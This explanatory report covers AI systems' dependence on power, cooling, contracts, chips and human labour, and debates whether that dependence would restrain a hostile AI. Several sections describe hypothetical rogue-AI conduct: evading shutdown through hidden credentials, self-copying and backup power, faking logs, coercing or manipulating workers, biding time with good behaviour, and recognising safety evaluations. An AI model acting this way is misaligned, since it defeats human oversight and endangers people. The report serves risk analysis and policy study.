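# AI Systems' Knowledge of Their Own Physical and Economic Dependencies

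## What keeps an AI system running

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are software that runs on physical machines. Those machines need electricity, cooling, a network connection, spare parts and, after some years, replacement chips. They also need people to maintain them and someone to pay for it all. If any of these is lost, the system stops or shrinks, within a minute in some cases and only after years in others. Some writers on AI risk argue that this dependence would restrain a hostile AI, because harming people would stop the AI too. That could only work on an AI that knew what it depended on and how much, and most of that knowledge is ordinary engineering.

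### From a file of numbers to a running system

The core of an AI system is a model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer produces the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts text and other data well. To run the model, a computer has to load the weights into the memory of accelerator chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which perform an enormous number of multiplications for each word of output. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks that fill a data center. McGlocklin (2026), in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, puts the price of a single AI rack at $3 million or more. A data center that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would cost an estimated $38 billion.

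A power cut stops the running copy of a model and erases any unsaved work. The weights on disk are unaffected, so engineers can load them again when the power returns, or load another copy in another building.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, instead of only answering questions. It might write and run programs, send email or rent more computers. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A dependency is anything whose loss would stop an AI system or reduce what it can do, immediately or after a delay.

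### Electricity and backup power

Most data centers take their power from the public grid, and their operators plan for it to fail occasionally. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, describes the usual arrangement in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, takes over the instant the grid voltage dips. Most of these are batteries, either large units that each carry 2 to 5 megawatts or small ones inside the racks that carry 3 to 4 kilowatts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, whose momentum drives a generator until a diesel engine starts. The batteries only have to last through a flicker or, in an outage, until the backup generators start, which can take up to ten seconds according to Mission Critical's *What's hiding in high density deployments*. An electrical designer writing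 in Power Magazine says that a successful switch often involves no bang or smoke, and that the servers keep running without dropping a transaction.

From then on, the site depends on diesel fuel, the trucks that deliver it, and the generators that burn it. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environment agency, reports that data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025 after a fire knocked out the substation that served them. But generators also need mechanics to keep them running. ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* (2013) describes an outage in Lower Manhattan after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when the utility shut off the power on a Monday evening and did not begin to restore it until Saturday. Three days in, the generators at a data center belonging to the company Zayo began to malfunction. Staff switched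 off part of the cooling to reduce the load and avoid losing the whole site, and the temperature soon rose out of control.

Some data center developers now build their own gas plants because a grid connection takes too long. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects with on-site power as the main supply, with a total announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts. In July 2026, a small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and switched to diesel. In October, Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported that developers were breaking turbines and calling power companies for help because they had no maintenance expertise. An off-grid site therefore still depends on outside workers, relying on turbine mechanics and a gas pipeline instead of the utility's line crews.

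### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which a cooling system has to remove. Of all the dependencies, cooling has the smallest margin for failure. In a power failure, it can stop almost immediately while the servers keep running on batteries and producing heat. Wild, in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, warns that equipment may slow down or shut off within seconds unless the pumps have their own uninterruptible power supply or the site has stored cooling. An older laboratory study, *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, varied the processor load, coolant temperature and server type, and found that a liquid cooling failure can shut a data center down in less than a minute.

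Those servers held conventional processors, so the exact figure may not apply to current AI hardware, but newer designs look more vulnerable to a cooling failure. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's latest AI servers, the Rubin generation, which cool every component with liquid and have no fans. They can run on coolant as warm as 45°C, which saves energy, but if the liquid stops moving, they have no airflow as a backup.

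When cooling fails in a room that relies on chilled air, staff have only minutes to respond. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* describes an older outage at the hosting company Hosting365. A short circuit in one fan coil blew a fuse that the other chillers relied on. The temperature rose by about 2°C a minute, and within 15 minutes parts of the room were above 40°C. Servers began shutting down automatically, and staff turned off the rest. Staff found the fault within ten minutes and had replaced the fuses and restarted the chillers within twenty, but this was too late to keep the servers running. Cooling failures still cause outages despite better equipment. In November 2025, one at a CyrusOne data center near Chicago stopped futures trading at the CME exchange for about ten hours.

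Some causes of cooling failure develop slowly. McGlocklin's list of the usual causes includes pump problems, leaks, faulty sensors and coolant that has gradually degraded. A failure that takes one minute can therefore have been developing for a long time.

### Network, contracts and money

If a data center loses its network connection, its chips can still run the model, but requests can't reach the model and agents can't use tools outside the building. These effects begin immediately and end as soon as somebody restores the connection.

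AI systems also depend on contracts, which fail more slowly than power or cooling. AI developers rent much of their hardware from other companies under agreements that can be canceled. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites an example from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic, which develops Claude, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers. The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose access to those machines within about three months, even if all the power and cooling equipment kept working.

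The money for such contracts has to come from investors and customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that, according to the document the company filed for its share sale, Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave at any time. A fall in demand would first reduce the company's margins. If it lasted, Anthropic would presumably have to give up hardware and run fewer copies of its models.

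### Technicians, spare parts and new chips

Large computer systems usually fail one part at a time. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models reports 419 unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours, and traces most of them to hardware. Software handled nearly all of these, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. Software can restart a job on healthy machines, but it can't repair the broken one, so automation delays the need for a technician without removing it.

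AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. If chips with a six-year life failed at an even rate, a site with no replacements would lose a little over 1% of its original stock each month, and users might hardly notice for the first few months. This is a rough estimate, since real failures cluster. Supporting parts such as pumps and power units would probably cause trouble earlier, because a single one can serve a great many chips. The Hosting365 outage began with a fuse, and staff had replacements on hand. Without spares, a twenty-minute repair has to wait for a delivery, so a site cut off from them would more likely fail after months than after the years its chips could have lasted.

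Losing the supply of new chips would affect AI systems more slowly than losing any other dependency. AI Impacts describes the supply chain for advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key companies at each step and the steps scattered around the world. Much of the skill involved is engineers' tacit knowledge. If production stopped tomorrow, existing models would keep running, but developers could no longer add computing capacity, and the existing chips would wear out over the following years.

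### What happens when somebody pulls the plug

All these arrangements exist to keep computers running through accidents, but they work just as well against people who want to turn the computers off. In October 2026, researchers led by Jeff Colgan of Brown University examined what US authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), they conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

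They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end, and give a reason why each might fail:

1. The developer or the firm using the AI detects the problem. The AI may hide what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely.
2. They revoke its passwords and disconnect it from the network. It may hold credentials that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts the model down. Copies may already be running on machines outside the developer's control.
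4. The data center operator shuts the building down. The operator may refuse, be out of reach or be compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities force network companies to disconnect the site. They would have to reach many private firms, and one missed path is a problem.
6. The utility cuts the grid connection. Backup power may keep the site going, or the AI may use computers abroad.

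Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident that is not grave enough for everyone to ignore the law. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and gives the firm false logs. The original developer controls neither the agent nor the hardware. The article argues that the realistic way to stop the agent is through the courts, with cutting the power as a weak backstop. Grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, and an agent might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

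Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost the grid as evidence that a power cut might not stop an AI system. The best-documented candidates for these events are in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers.

On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, producing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data centers switched to backup power, 60 sites in all according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once*. NERC found that many of them had controls that switch a site to backup after three dips in about a minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it by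 hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

A similar event followed on February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the 2026 event moved about 3,800 megawatts onto backup power, nearly 4% of the load it was serving at the time. One group of data centers disconnected from the grid when a line failed. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. The customers were back on the grid within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, that accompany Wharton's (2026) *Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

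These are fairly mild tests of a deliberate cut, because the grid as a whole was still working and the data centers' own controls took them off it (too early, in the opinion of a PJM official). They do show that dozens of sites can switch to backup at once and run on it for hours. The substation fire of 2025 comes closer to what an official order would do, and there the backup ran for days. An order that also stopped the fuel trucks would presumably succeed eventually. But that could take days, which is a long time if an agent can copy itself, and Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can act.

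### Why the delays matter

| Dependency | What its loss stops | How soon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid cooling | Chips slow down, then shut off | Seconds to a minute | Wild; laboratory study of liquid cooling |
| Air cooling | Servers overheat | Minutes | Hosting365 outage: about 15 minutes (Data Center Knowledge) |
| Network | Contact with users and tools | At once | Follows from how the systems work |
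| Grid power | Nothing, if the backup starts | No interruption | 3,800 MW switched over in July 2026 (PJM) |
| Backup generators and fuel | The whole site | Days | Several days of running in 2025 (Gottlieb); trouble on day three in 2012 (ACHR News) |
| Hosting contract | Use of the machines | About three months | Ninety days' notice in the SpaceX agreement (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Technicians and spare parts | Single servers, then whole sites | Probably months | Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days |
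| New chips | Expansion at first, later everything | Years | GPU life of 5–7 years (AI Impacts) |

When an AI system loses something it depends on, most of the longer delays before it fails come from stocks, such as diesel in a tank, fuses on a shelf, or chips already in their racks. The computers perform as well as ever while the stock lasts, then may stop quite suddenly when it runs out. If a chip factory were destroyed, for example, AI models would still give the same answers the next morning. A system's good performance today is therefore little evidence that its slower supports are intact.

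The Virginia line failure of July 2026 is a small example. According to Dominion, the apparent cause was incorrectly tightened bolts. The bad joint overheated a metal sleeve, and a conductor pulled out of it at 7:56 a.m. The line had kept carrying power after the mistake, whenever it happened, and no measurement inside a data center would have revealed it. Even when the line failed, backup systems hid most of the effect from anyone using the computers.

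Delay also makes repair harder. For the slow dependencies, a warning may come too late to act on. By the time enough GPUs had worn out to start reducing a data center's capacity, the factories that could have made replacements might have stood idle for years, and their engineers might have moved on or died.

People are a special case because they refill every stock in the table. A data center that lost its technicians, along with the truck drivers and the utility's line crews, might run normally until the first bad storm. If the site had the disturbance-counting controls that NERC describes, three flickers in grid power within a minute would switch it to diesel. With nobody to reconnect it to the grid, it would stay on diesel until the tank was empty, even if the grid had recovered within a second.

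### One copy, every copy, and AI systems as a whole

An AI system's dependencies also vary with what "the system" means. A single running copy depends on particular chips, their coolant and the account that pays for them. The copy can be gone in under a minute, but for most purposes this hardly matters because another copy can take over its work.

Stopping every copy of a model is much harder than stopping one. The model survives as long as one set of weights remains somewhere, with enough hardware to run it. Colgan and colleagues note that serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. A local power or cooling failure would not stop every copy. The developer might be able to shut them all down if it controls all the hardware they are on, and its bankruptcy might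 also stop them. If the weights had leaked, neither event would stop every copy, though the leaked copies would still need someone to provide hardware and money.

AI systems as a whole can outlast any company or model, but they all depend on the power grid, chip factories and the industrial economy that supports both. At this level, the slow dependencies matter most. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a definition of an AI population that no longer depends on people. Such a self-sufficient population would have enough machinery of its own to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra writes that these AI systems would have to keep repairing and replacing their power supply and buildings just to stay running, probably with large numbers of robots. To grow, they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it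 and etch the wafers into chips.

Skill alone would not meet the definition. Cotra considers a case in which AI systems could do all of this work, but people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy the necessary robots in time to save the grid.

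## Why dependence on people might restrain a hostile AI

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, begin with this remark and use a mathematical model to ask when it would hold for AI. Writers on AI risk usually have a narrower version in mind, about an AI that might otherwise have reason to kill everyone. It has four premises and a conclusion:

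1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. It can achieve them only if it keeps running.
3. It can keep running only if people maintain and supply it.
4. It knows this.
5. So it will not destroy the people it needs.

Premise 3 is true today, though a data center might run for days or months without people before it stopped. Premises 1 and 2 are guesses about what a future AI would want, and premise 4 is about what it would believe. The conclusion covers only the people the AI needs.

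### Killing everyone as suicide

AI Impacts made the argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the system that sustained it. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI," the author writes, using the abbreviation for transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to remake society.

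AI Impacts grants that such an AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but thinks it couldn't be confident of this without trying. Robots with hands as good as human hands wouldn't be enough, because most people already have such hands and still have to learn a trade. An AI that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its own future.

A hostile AI could first practice the work it depends on people to do. AI Impacts replies that people would probably notice. An AI far more capable than any person might easily hide its intentions, but it would find a chip factory or a power grid much harder to hide. This looks like the weakest of the replies, because it assumes that the AI would have to practice in secret. Companies will probably give AI systems this work as soon as the systems can do it, so an AI could learn to run a chip factory on the job, with the owner's encouragement.

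A hostile AI might try to enslave or persuade the people with the skills it needs until it had learned those skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this is possible but hard, since the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are scattered across the world. Winning over a small, hand-picked group would be much easier, so the strength of this argument depends on how many people the AI would need.

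The remaining objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that Yudkowsky's picture assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI would need to survive to pursue them. If the AI has no long-term goals, the argument from dependence fails, but there is also much less reason to expect it to kill everyone. That expectation rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gather resources and gain control. AI Impacts concedes that the possibility remains, since some people kill others and then themselves.

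Some readers thought AI Impacts had underestimated the AI. One complained that the author had missed obvious partial solutions by not trying to think as an AI facing these problems would. Another, commenting on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggested that the AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or that there might be enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair things.

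A hostile AI might not have years to learn to manage without people, because the diesel for its backup generators would run out long before its chips wore out. Fully automated chip factories would be little help if no robot could reconnect a substation.

A third reader argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have made itself independent of people first. That may well be right about Yudkowsky's scenario, but it doesn't apply to a weaker AI that could kill a great many people slowly or clumsily.

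### When AI might stop needing people

Premise 3 would become false once AI was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, meaning it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra chose this milestone partly because misaligned AI systems would have to reach it before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries.

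In 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. Cotra kept to her forecast of ten years.

Much of the gap comes from their views on robots. Factories already produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks this is mostly because their control software is poor, in which case better AI would make existing bodies useful. She expects AI to gain many physical skills at once from training on a very broad range of tasks, much as it did with coding and essay writing.

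Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate once AI systems have the skills, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also allows that a superintelligence might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves.

Lee thinks that robot bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that needed factory repairs every week would be impractical. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, he expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

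Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled, box-shaped robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he watched them at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he can't think of any major technical breakthrough they needed.

Starship is decent evidence that a working robot can spread slowly when it saves little money. It is weaker evidence about chip factories, where automation could be much more profitable, as the moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out. Lee wasn't sure. He suspects most of the routine work in those factories is already automated, and the hard part is expertise nobody has written down. Cotra thinks AI systems could learn that expertise too, through training or trial and error.

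Cotra and Lee would watch much of the same evidence over the next few years, especially the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots, but they disagree about what partial automation would mean. Cotra would look for machines of any kind taking over more of the work in chip making and power production. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest, possibly for a long time. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

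### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She would like someone to map the whole system and track how that number falls. The number could get very low before it reached zero. In the debate, she described an AI population that relied on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Those people would do unskilled work, wearing cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them.

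Lee accepts that people taking instructions from an AI could sustain it a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, though he is unsure of the exact figure. The jobs robots couldn't do are spread all over the world. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that robots can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings. He also argues that dependence on only a thousand people would not last, because an AI that close to independence could use bad robots instead and replace the robots as they broke.

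If Cotra is right, the third reply from AI Impacts is much weaker, because persuading or coercing tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries would be extremely hard. But if an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, Cotra notes, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

Even Lee's figure of 80 million workers, about 1% of the world's population, would leave most people unprotected. The AI would also need the people who supply those workers with food, medicine and housing. The total might then be several times larger, but it would still be well short of everyone.

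The workers might not be safe either, if others could do the same job. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. In the model, when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other, and each ends up with no more than it would have if bargaining failed. A country whose technicians are easy to replace would therefore get little protection from the AI's need for technicians.

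### Dependence as an obstacle to extinction

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, approached the question from the other end in May 2025. Its team set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove itself wrong with three kinds of disaster:

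- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
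- **Climate.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to conceal its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because completing the extinction would take further action after society had started to collapse. In the disease scenario, according to the passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

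The AI Impacts post treats dependence as a reason for the AI not to start an attack, while RAND treats it as an obstacle to finishing one. The obstacle is more robust because it works even if the AI doesn't know it depends on people, but it takes effect very late. An AI that released the pathogens without understanding that it needed people would probably fail to cause extinction, but it might kill billions before it failed.

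Critics replied that extinction was the wrong test, and that RAND had no good reason to expect a future AI to limit itself to these three methods. People who take power by force seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of some 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control could then take its time pursuing any other goal, including extinction.

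This is a fair warning against taking comfort from the RAND study, although Vermeer's team deliberately limited the study to extinction. It is also compatible with the argument from dependence, because an occupier usually wants the population to keep working.

### What would still be possible

The first two premises assume that the AI cares about the future and needs to survive into it. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a LessWrong post with a similar argument, describes the worst case as a genocidal AI that doesn't try to preserve itself. Even that AI might want to survive long enough to check that nobody else had survived. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) repeats the usual reason to expect AI systems to protect themselves, which is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

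Dependence on people is less of a restraint if the AI's goal has an end date. An AI that only has to finish something by Friday doesn't need the power grid to keep working after that. An AI also wouldn't need to survive if it expected another system to carry on its work.

The economist Thompson also shows how much an AI's restraint depends on its patience. In his model, a superintelligence that cares nothing for people can trade with them or steal from them. Even if people can neither punish nor escape it, a patient AI does better by taking only part of what they produce, because people who lose everything produce less for it to take later. Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat. The worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. The AI in his model wants people's goods rather than their maintenance work, but the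 same reasoning should apply to both.

An AI that keeps people alive because it needs them may still treat them badly. Mohseni's model gives a limit on what it would give up for them. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people's cooperation, so that 0 means complete dependence and 1 means complete independence. If people receive a share x of all resources, and this is enough to keep them working, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − x. If the AI takes everything, its output is proportional to θ. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore share only if 1 − x > θ, or in other words

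x < 1 − θ.

An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep them. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises its output with people and its output without them in the same proportion.

That is the most people could get, and they might get much less. Mohseni finds that an AI with enough bargaining power would pay people only enough to keep them working, which could leave them worse off than before AI existed, even if the AI depended on them completely.

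Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists payment and promises among the ways a misaligned AI could get people to work for it, and notes that some people will do illegal work for money. The Spectator reports that in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Impacts post expects the cheapest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

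Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Current systems do not seem close to this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of that time could not cause humanity to lose control. If a later system could, its need for people would give it a reason to keep them working, and perhaps to prevent them from leaving.

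A misaligned AI might also wait. If companies are going to automate mines, power plants and chip factories, it has little reason to hurry, and good behavior in the meantime would be consistent with almost any plan. RAND has since warned that a software update could one day put a hostile AI in control of millions of robots. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labor, chips and power they need still requires people.

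### Dependence without belief

The remaining premise, premise 4, is that the AI knows it needs people. Lo and Zhao's model gives a reason to doubt that this knowledge matters. It treats people and AI systems as two populations under natural selection. In the model, a shared failure occasionally hits many AI systems at once, and people restore them. Some of the AI's activity helps people, while the rest serves only its own replication and harms them, and this harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

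If AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves fewer people to repair them, so failures reduce the number of AI systems and the harm they do. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population will almost surely not dwindle to zero. This result doesn't require the AI systems to understand their dependence on people. The protection can disappear once AI systems can restore themselves well enough to grow in number without people.

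This result relies on feedback, so it applies only to harm that is slow enough for the loss of support to weaken the AI while there are still people left to save. An engineered pandemic might kill most people within months, before the data centers fail. Dependence could prevent such a fast and irreversible act only if the AI expected the consequences beforehand.

For acts of this kind, there are four possibilities, assuming that the AI has long-term goals and acts on its beliefs:

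| | It believes that it needs people | It believes that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **It does need people** | Restrained | Unrestrained, and may destroy itself |
| **It doesn't need people** | Restrained by a false belief | Unrestrained |

Dependence on people restrains a hostile AI only if the AI believes it is dependent. An AI that wrongly believed it needed people would be just as restrained as one that was right, at least until it found out. Its actual dependence determines what happens to it after it chooses whether to hold back.

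The belief also has to be fairly detailed. An AI might know that data centers need technicians without realizing that the machines it runs on need them too. It might know that it needs some people but badly underestimate how many. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the system, and it isn't clear how replaceable those people are. If human experts couldn't tell whether AI had become self-sufficient, an AI could misjudge this too.

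Another LessWrong commenter thought the first systems to worry about might be those that can cause great harm but can't avoid harm to their own interests. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor acts out the part of an evil AI and seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without working out what will follow. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call the right people, but nobody is there to answer and the phones don't work.

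## What situational-awareness tests show, and what they leave out

An AI would hold back from harming the people it needs only if it knew that it needed them. The closest thing researchers regularly test is situational awareness. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define this as a model's ability to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They divide it into three parts:

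- self-knowledge: the model knows what it is, what properties it has, how it relates to others and how it works inside
- inferences: it can draw plausible conclusions about its situation
- actions: it acts on what it knows and has concluded

Knowledge of a dependency involves facts, inferences, and actions. For example, a model might know that it runs on chips that need cooling, infer that a leak in the building's pipes would threaten it, and avoid causing one.

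A model could pick up general knowledge, such as the fact that data centers need cooling, from any trade magazine. Self-locating knowledge is knowing that a general fact applies to oneself, here and now, as in "I am running in a data center in Virginia, and those diesel generators are my backup supply." An agent could have the first kind without the second. For example, it could know exactly what happens to a data center when its substation fails, and then disable a substation without realizing that it was running in one of the buildings that substation powers.

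Reasoning can close part of this gap. In *Position: The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that the rules of logic are the same whether the premises concern the outside world or the reasoner, so any general improvement in a model's reasoning should also help it work out its own situation. In one example, a model notices that a series of requests is becoming more sensitive, recalls that safety evaluations follow this pattern, and deduces that it is probably in one. A model can deduce its dependencies in the same way. If it knows that large models run in data centers, that data centers need people, and that it is a large model, it can conclude that it probably needs people too.

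General knowledge of its dependencies might be enough for an AI deciding whether to kill everyone, because every AI system now depends on people, wherever it runs. For smaller acts, such as disabling one substation or bankrupting one company, whether the AI harms itself depends on details such as its location. It can't deduce those details from premises that don't contain them.

Sahoo and colleagues also propose five levels of situational awareness. At the first, a model recognizes that it is an AI. The next four levels add the ability to tell one context from another, understand its training, reason about how its outputs affect its future existence, and predict its own behavior. The fourth level is the closest to knowledge of dependencies, but the threat they consider there is that a developer will retrain the model or decline to release it. None of the levels covers the machinery that keeps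 a model running.

### What a model can learn about its own support

A model's largest source of information about its dependencies is its training text, which presumably includes outage reports, trade magazines and company filings. Together, these describe most of the equipment and contracts that AI systems rely on. The training text doesn't cover events after the developer collected it, or details the provider never published, such as which buildings serve which model or how much diesel is in the backup generators' tanks.

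Most of what a new model has read about the hardware behind AI systems was written before the model existed, so it mainly describes the model's predecessors. For example, a Claude model that finished training before SpaceX published its prospectus could not have learned from it that Anthropic was renting SpaceX's machines.

A model gets information about the present only through its context, which is all the text that the surrounding software sends it, including the user's request and tool results. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured the power, energy, time and text that agents used while working on electrical design problems. The agents could not see these figures. A model doesn't know how long it has been running, how much power it is drawing or how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it has produced unless the software writes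 this information into the context. The software also stops any run that reaches a set number of tokens, and the model can't see that limit unless the software reports it. An agent can therefore run out of something it depends on without being able to check how much was left.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that an operator may give an agent internal security documents or a description of the network. The agent may also store what it finds in logs or memory, where later copies can read it. A test of the model alone would miss this knowledge.

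An agent with a command line can also inspect a machine directly by listing its processors, reading configuration files and searching the logs. But that machine may not be the one running the model. In the kind of setup that Li, Gunawardena and Li describe, a workstation runs the design software, while the model can run on a separate device or in a cloud provider's data center. An agent that checked the workstation's temperature would learn nothing about the chips running the model. Even on the machine running the model, the agent would usually find no trace of the pumps, generators and fuel tanks, which have their own control systems.

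### Whether a model can sense its own hardware

The available experiments suggest that models don't detect problems with their own hardware unless they are specially trained to, whereas people can notice a fever without a thermometer.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether models can tell that they have been quantized, meaning that their weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. They took four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the 16-bit originals. Using 240 question variants, they asked each version whether anything was wrong with it, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had. The 8-bit versions answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit versions answered differently, but not in any consistent direction. Showing the models text they had written didn't help them detect the quantization.

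However, when Izawa and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, it could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onward. A similar classifier that used the models' written text was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With further training, the models learned to report their own precision, but they failed again when the researchers switched to an unfamiliar method of quantization.

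In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) explains that models have difficulty reporting their own internal states because they never observe those states during ordinary training. Geiping trained models to report them. Some models send each piece of text through a few of many specialized parts, called experts. After training, one such model could name the top expert at a given layer about 70% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

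These were small models, and a larger one might detect more. But changes in cooling or power would probably be harder to detect than quantization, which changes the numbers in every calculation. A chip that slows down because it is too hot should still produce the same numbers, and the model has no clock to measure the delay. A switch from the grid to diesel would change nothing inside the chip. A model would need somebody to connect it to instruments to detect either one.

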